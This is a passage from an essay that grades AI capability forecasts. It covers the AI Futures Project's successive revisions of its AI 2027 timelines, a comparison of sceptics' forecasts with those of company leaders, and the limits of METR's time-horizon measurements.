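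Multiplying also stops working as scores approach 100%. Some people who expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified reasoned that scores rise fastest in the middle of the range, and their forecast was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

The two mistakes also don't fully explain his worst forecast, a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. Better arithmetic wouldn't have corrected that belief about how AI works.

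### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecast dates several times and published its reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described how companies might automate coding early in 2027 and have AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year.

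Many people took *AI 2027* as a forecast of human-level AI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, had already said that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that readers should treat the scenario as a fast case, so the note looks less like an excuse made up afterward.

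The group has since changed its dates four times. It uses three milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose, and a superhuman coder is slightly stronger. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of revision | What changed | Main reasons | Could outsiders check them? |
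|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 in the group's model, using Eli Lifland's estimates | A programming error, a hidden assumption, slower growth in inputs | Mostly |
| April 2026 | Automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | New measurements of AI's software skills, and one very impressive model | The measurements, but not the impression |
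| August 2026 | Dates moved slightly earlier | New methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers | Revenue yes, the speed-up hardly |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher moved from about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) to 2027 | An estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic | Only in part |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the five-year forecast change of December 2025 into parts. About two years came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. The old model's treatment of this speedup contained a programming error and an unintended assumption that software never gets harder to improve. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and accounting for the compute that experiments use added about another. Changes to other estimates added the last year.

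This explanation was unusually easy to check, because people can confirm a programming error or a hidden assumption without waiting for human-level AI. Kokotajlo also made a testable prediction. He thought AI progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. He didn't think they could keep expanding it so fast, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Nearly a year later, the slowdown hasn't happened.

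In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again, mainly because AI's ability to do long software tasks was growing faster than they had estimated. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

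That impression probably didn't matter much. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Lifland, who didn't make this change, moved his date at least as much as Kokotajlo did.

### Marking the scenario

The AI Futures Project also compares real events with *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure depends heavily on the method of calculation. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of prediction gives 75%. Progress on the length of software tasks was slightly ahead of what the group's 2025 model implied for the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph that the group had drawn incorrectly.

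Even a forecast of a single test score can be hard to grade. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project reported that the best actual score was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, gave the same model's score as 80% and called the prediction remarkably close.

The blog Second Thoughts criticized the 65% figure more broadly for relying on measures remote from what AI can do in the real world. The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is closer to practical use but very uncertain. After the group published the scenario, the evaluator METR found in an experiment that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The group therefore decided that it had overestimated AI's help in early 2025. It now puts the speed-up at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally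 assumed for the start of that year. One member told readers that the low mark was arguably too harsh, because AI had become much more helpful during 2025.

By August 2026 the group estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores. The group also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong to predict that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI companies together by mid-2026. Nothing like that seems to have happened.

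*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also introduced a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

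The date depends heavily on the initial guess for the speed-up. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible figure. From that starting point, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes about 8.9 doublings and moves the date to 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave him similar dates to the revenue method and the older method based on task length, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen some results from the simple version before he chose his inputs.

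### A model that failed within three months

In early November 2026, METR published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

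All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and found several possible causes but no firm answer. So their latest date rests on new evidence and several simple extrapolations, not on a tested explanation of the error. That can be reasonable, just as pollsters could improve in 2024 without knowing exactly why their 2020 polls were off. But whatever caused the model's error in August could still be affecting it.

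The error also concerns the part of the model that the group corrected most in December 2025. The original model overestimated how much AI speeds up research, partly because of the programming error, and its replacement seems to have underestimated it. By this measure, events are five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although they were well behind it in February. If the scenario's dates prove right, the group will have reached them with a faulty model, as some climate scientists did when they predicted temperatures correctly in the 1970s.

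The new evidence is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, an acceleration of 1.3 times implies an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would have been much less surprising under the August model. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the parts that METR found most informative.

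### Do sceptics explain their errors any better?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of today's AI methods, was badly wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast the kind of progress that followed. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks should be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Lean is such a system, so he could defend this broader view by saying that the Riemann proof came from the kind of combination he had recommended. Researchers could test this by comparing the same AI models with and without such tools. But the defence wouldn't excuse his forecast, because he already knew that developers could combine the two kinds of system when he dismissed Schmidt's prediction.

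The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts dates on his predictions, which makes them easier to check. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he expected the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that researchers had already published. He later counted ChatGPT and similar systems as fulfilling this prediction. The timing fits well, and researchers had published the transformer, the architecture behind these systems, in 2017. He was right that something important was coming, but the transformer is itself a form of deep learning, so a strict judge might not count the prediction as correct.

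*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute this, since AI can be brilliant at mathematics and still take years to change how offices work. The small effects on employment and GDP so far support this view. The growth in AI revenue counts against it, because customers seem to be adopting AI faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that spending is not the same as useful adoption, but they would then need to say what level of use would change their minds.

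FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the *AI 2027* timeline, was also sceptical of its speed. It had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. In October 2025 it still held that view, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents didn't yet work well enough. Within six months, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that such agents had become far more useful and popular. The obstacle FutureSearch cited has therefore shrunk, which should move its forecast date earlier, but nobody has yet built a superhuman coder, so FutureSearch could still be right.

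### Company leaders' missed dates

Leaders of AI companies have mostly made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts and had settled five of them by September. Only one of the five came true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the misses were forecasts by company leaders for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI had said that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that AI agents would join the workforce.

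Todd's verdict on company leaders is kinder than the Ledger's one success in five. He finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader would have done well to assume that anything promised within six months would take six to 18. The two verdicts are compatible because the Ledger marks a forecast wrong if the event misses its deadline, even by a month. A forecaster whose predictions always came true a few months late would score zero there, but could still be a useful guide because readers could correct for the delay, as a supervisor could correct the students' thesis dates by adding two-thirds.

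Such a correction works only if the forecast is clear and the delay is fairly regular. Musk didn't say what AI would have to be smarter at, so people could argue for years over when his forecast came true. The Ledger also picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

Forecasts that haven't reached their deadline must be graded differently. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It found three major predictions on track, four undecided and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that open-source AI models would fade in importance. The scorecard states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to explain away a later failure. But a prediction that is on track can still fail. Chess programs were improving in 1960, and Simon's ten-year chess forecast was still off by 30 years.

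### What can METR's trend predict?

Many of these forecasts depend on one set of measurements by METR, which gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter because it has to succeed more often.

Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but at varying rates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they didn't. One researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), assumed a doubling every four months for their own planning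 and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings, or 20 months, away.

Cotra's forecast shows how much the assumed speed of growth matters. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a range of 15 to 40. Doubling every four months would have given 40 hours.

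By early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February. But in November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is close to her original guess. METR used new and harder tasks for that figure, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, Cotra may have been too quick to say she was wrong.

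The trend has fit *AI 2027* poorly. On a typical path at the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd forecast about six hours, and in October he seemed to be on track. That is a 20-fold difference, or 4.3 doublings, which would take about 17 months at four months per doubling. So progress is far behind the scenario on time horizons but, by the group's reading of METR's other report, five months ahead of it on how much AI speeds up research.

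Measurement has also become harder as AI has improved. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has had to guess how long a person would take. Its 12-hour estimate in early 2026 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Those limits are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Another problem, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, is that METR seems to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

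The results also depend on the kind of task, so one time horizon can't describe all kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks when the work is software whose answers can be checked easily and with few resources. Greenblatt, its author, had expected a factor of four and says he was wrong. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

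Even perfect measurements wouldn't show how long a time horizon AI needs to automate coding. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether it would need one month or 100 years. He also had to decide whether the horizon would keep doubling faster and faster. His model predicted an automated coder in 2029 if it did. With a constant doubling time, the model predicted 2034, or 2030 if he used the faster rate since 2024.
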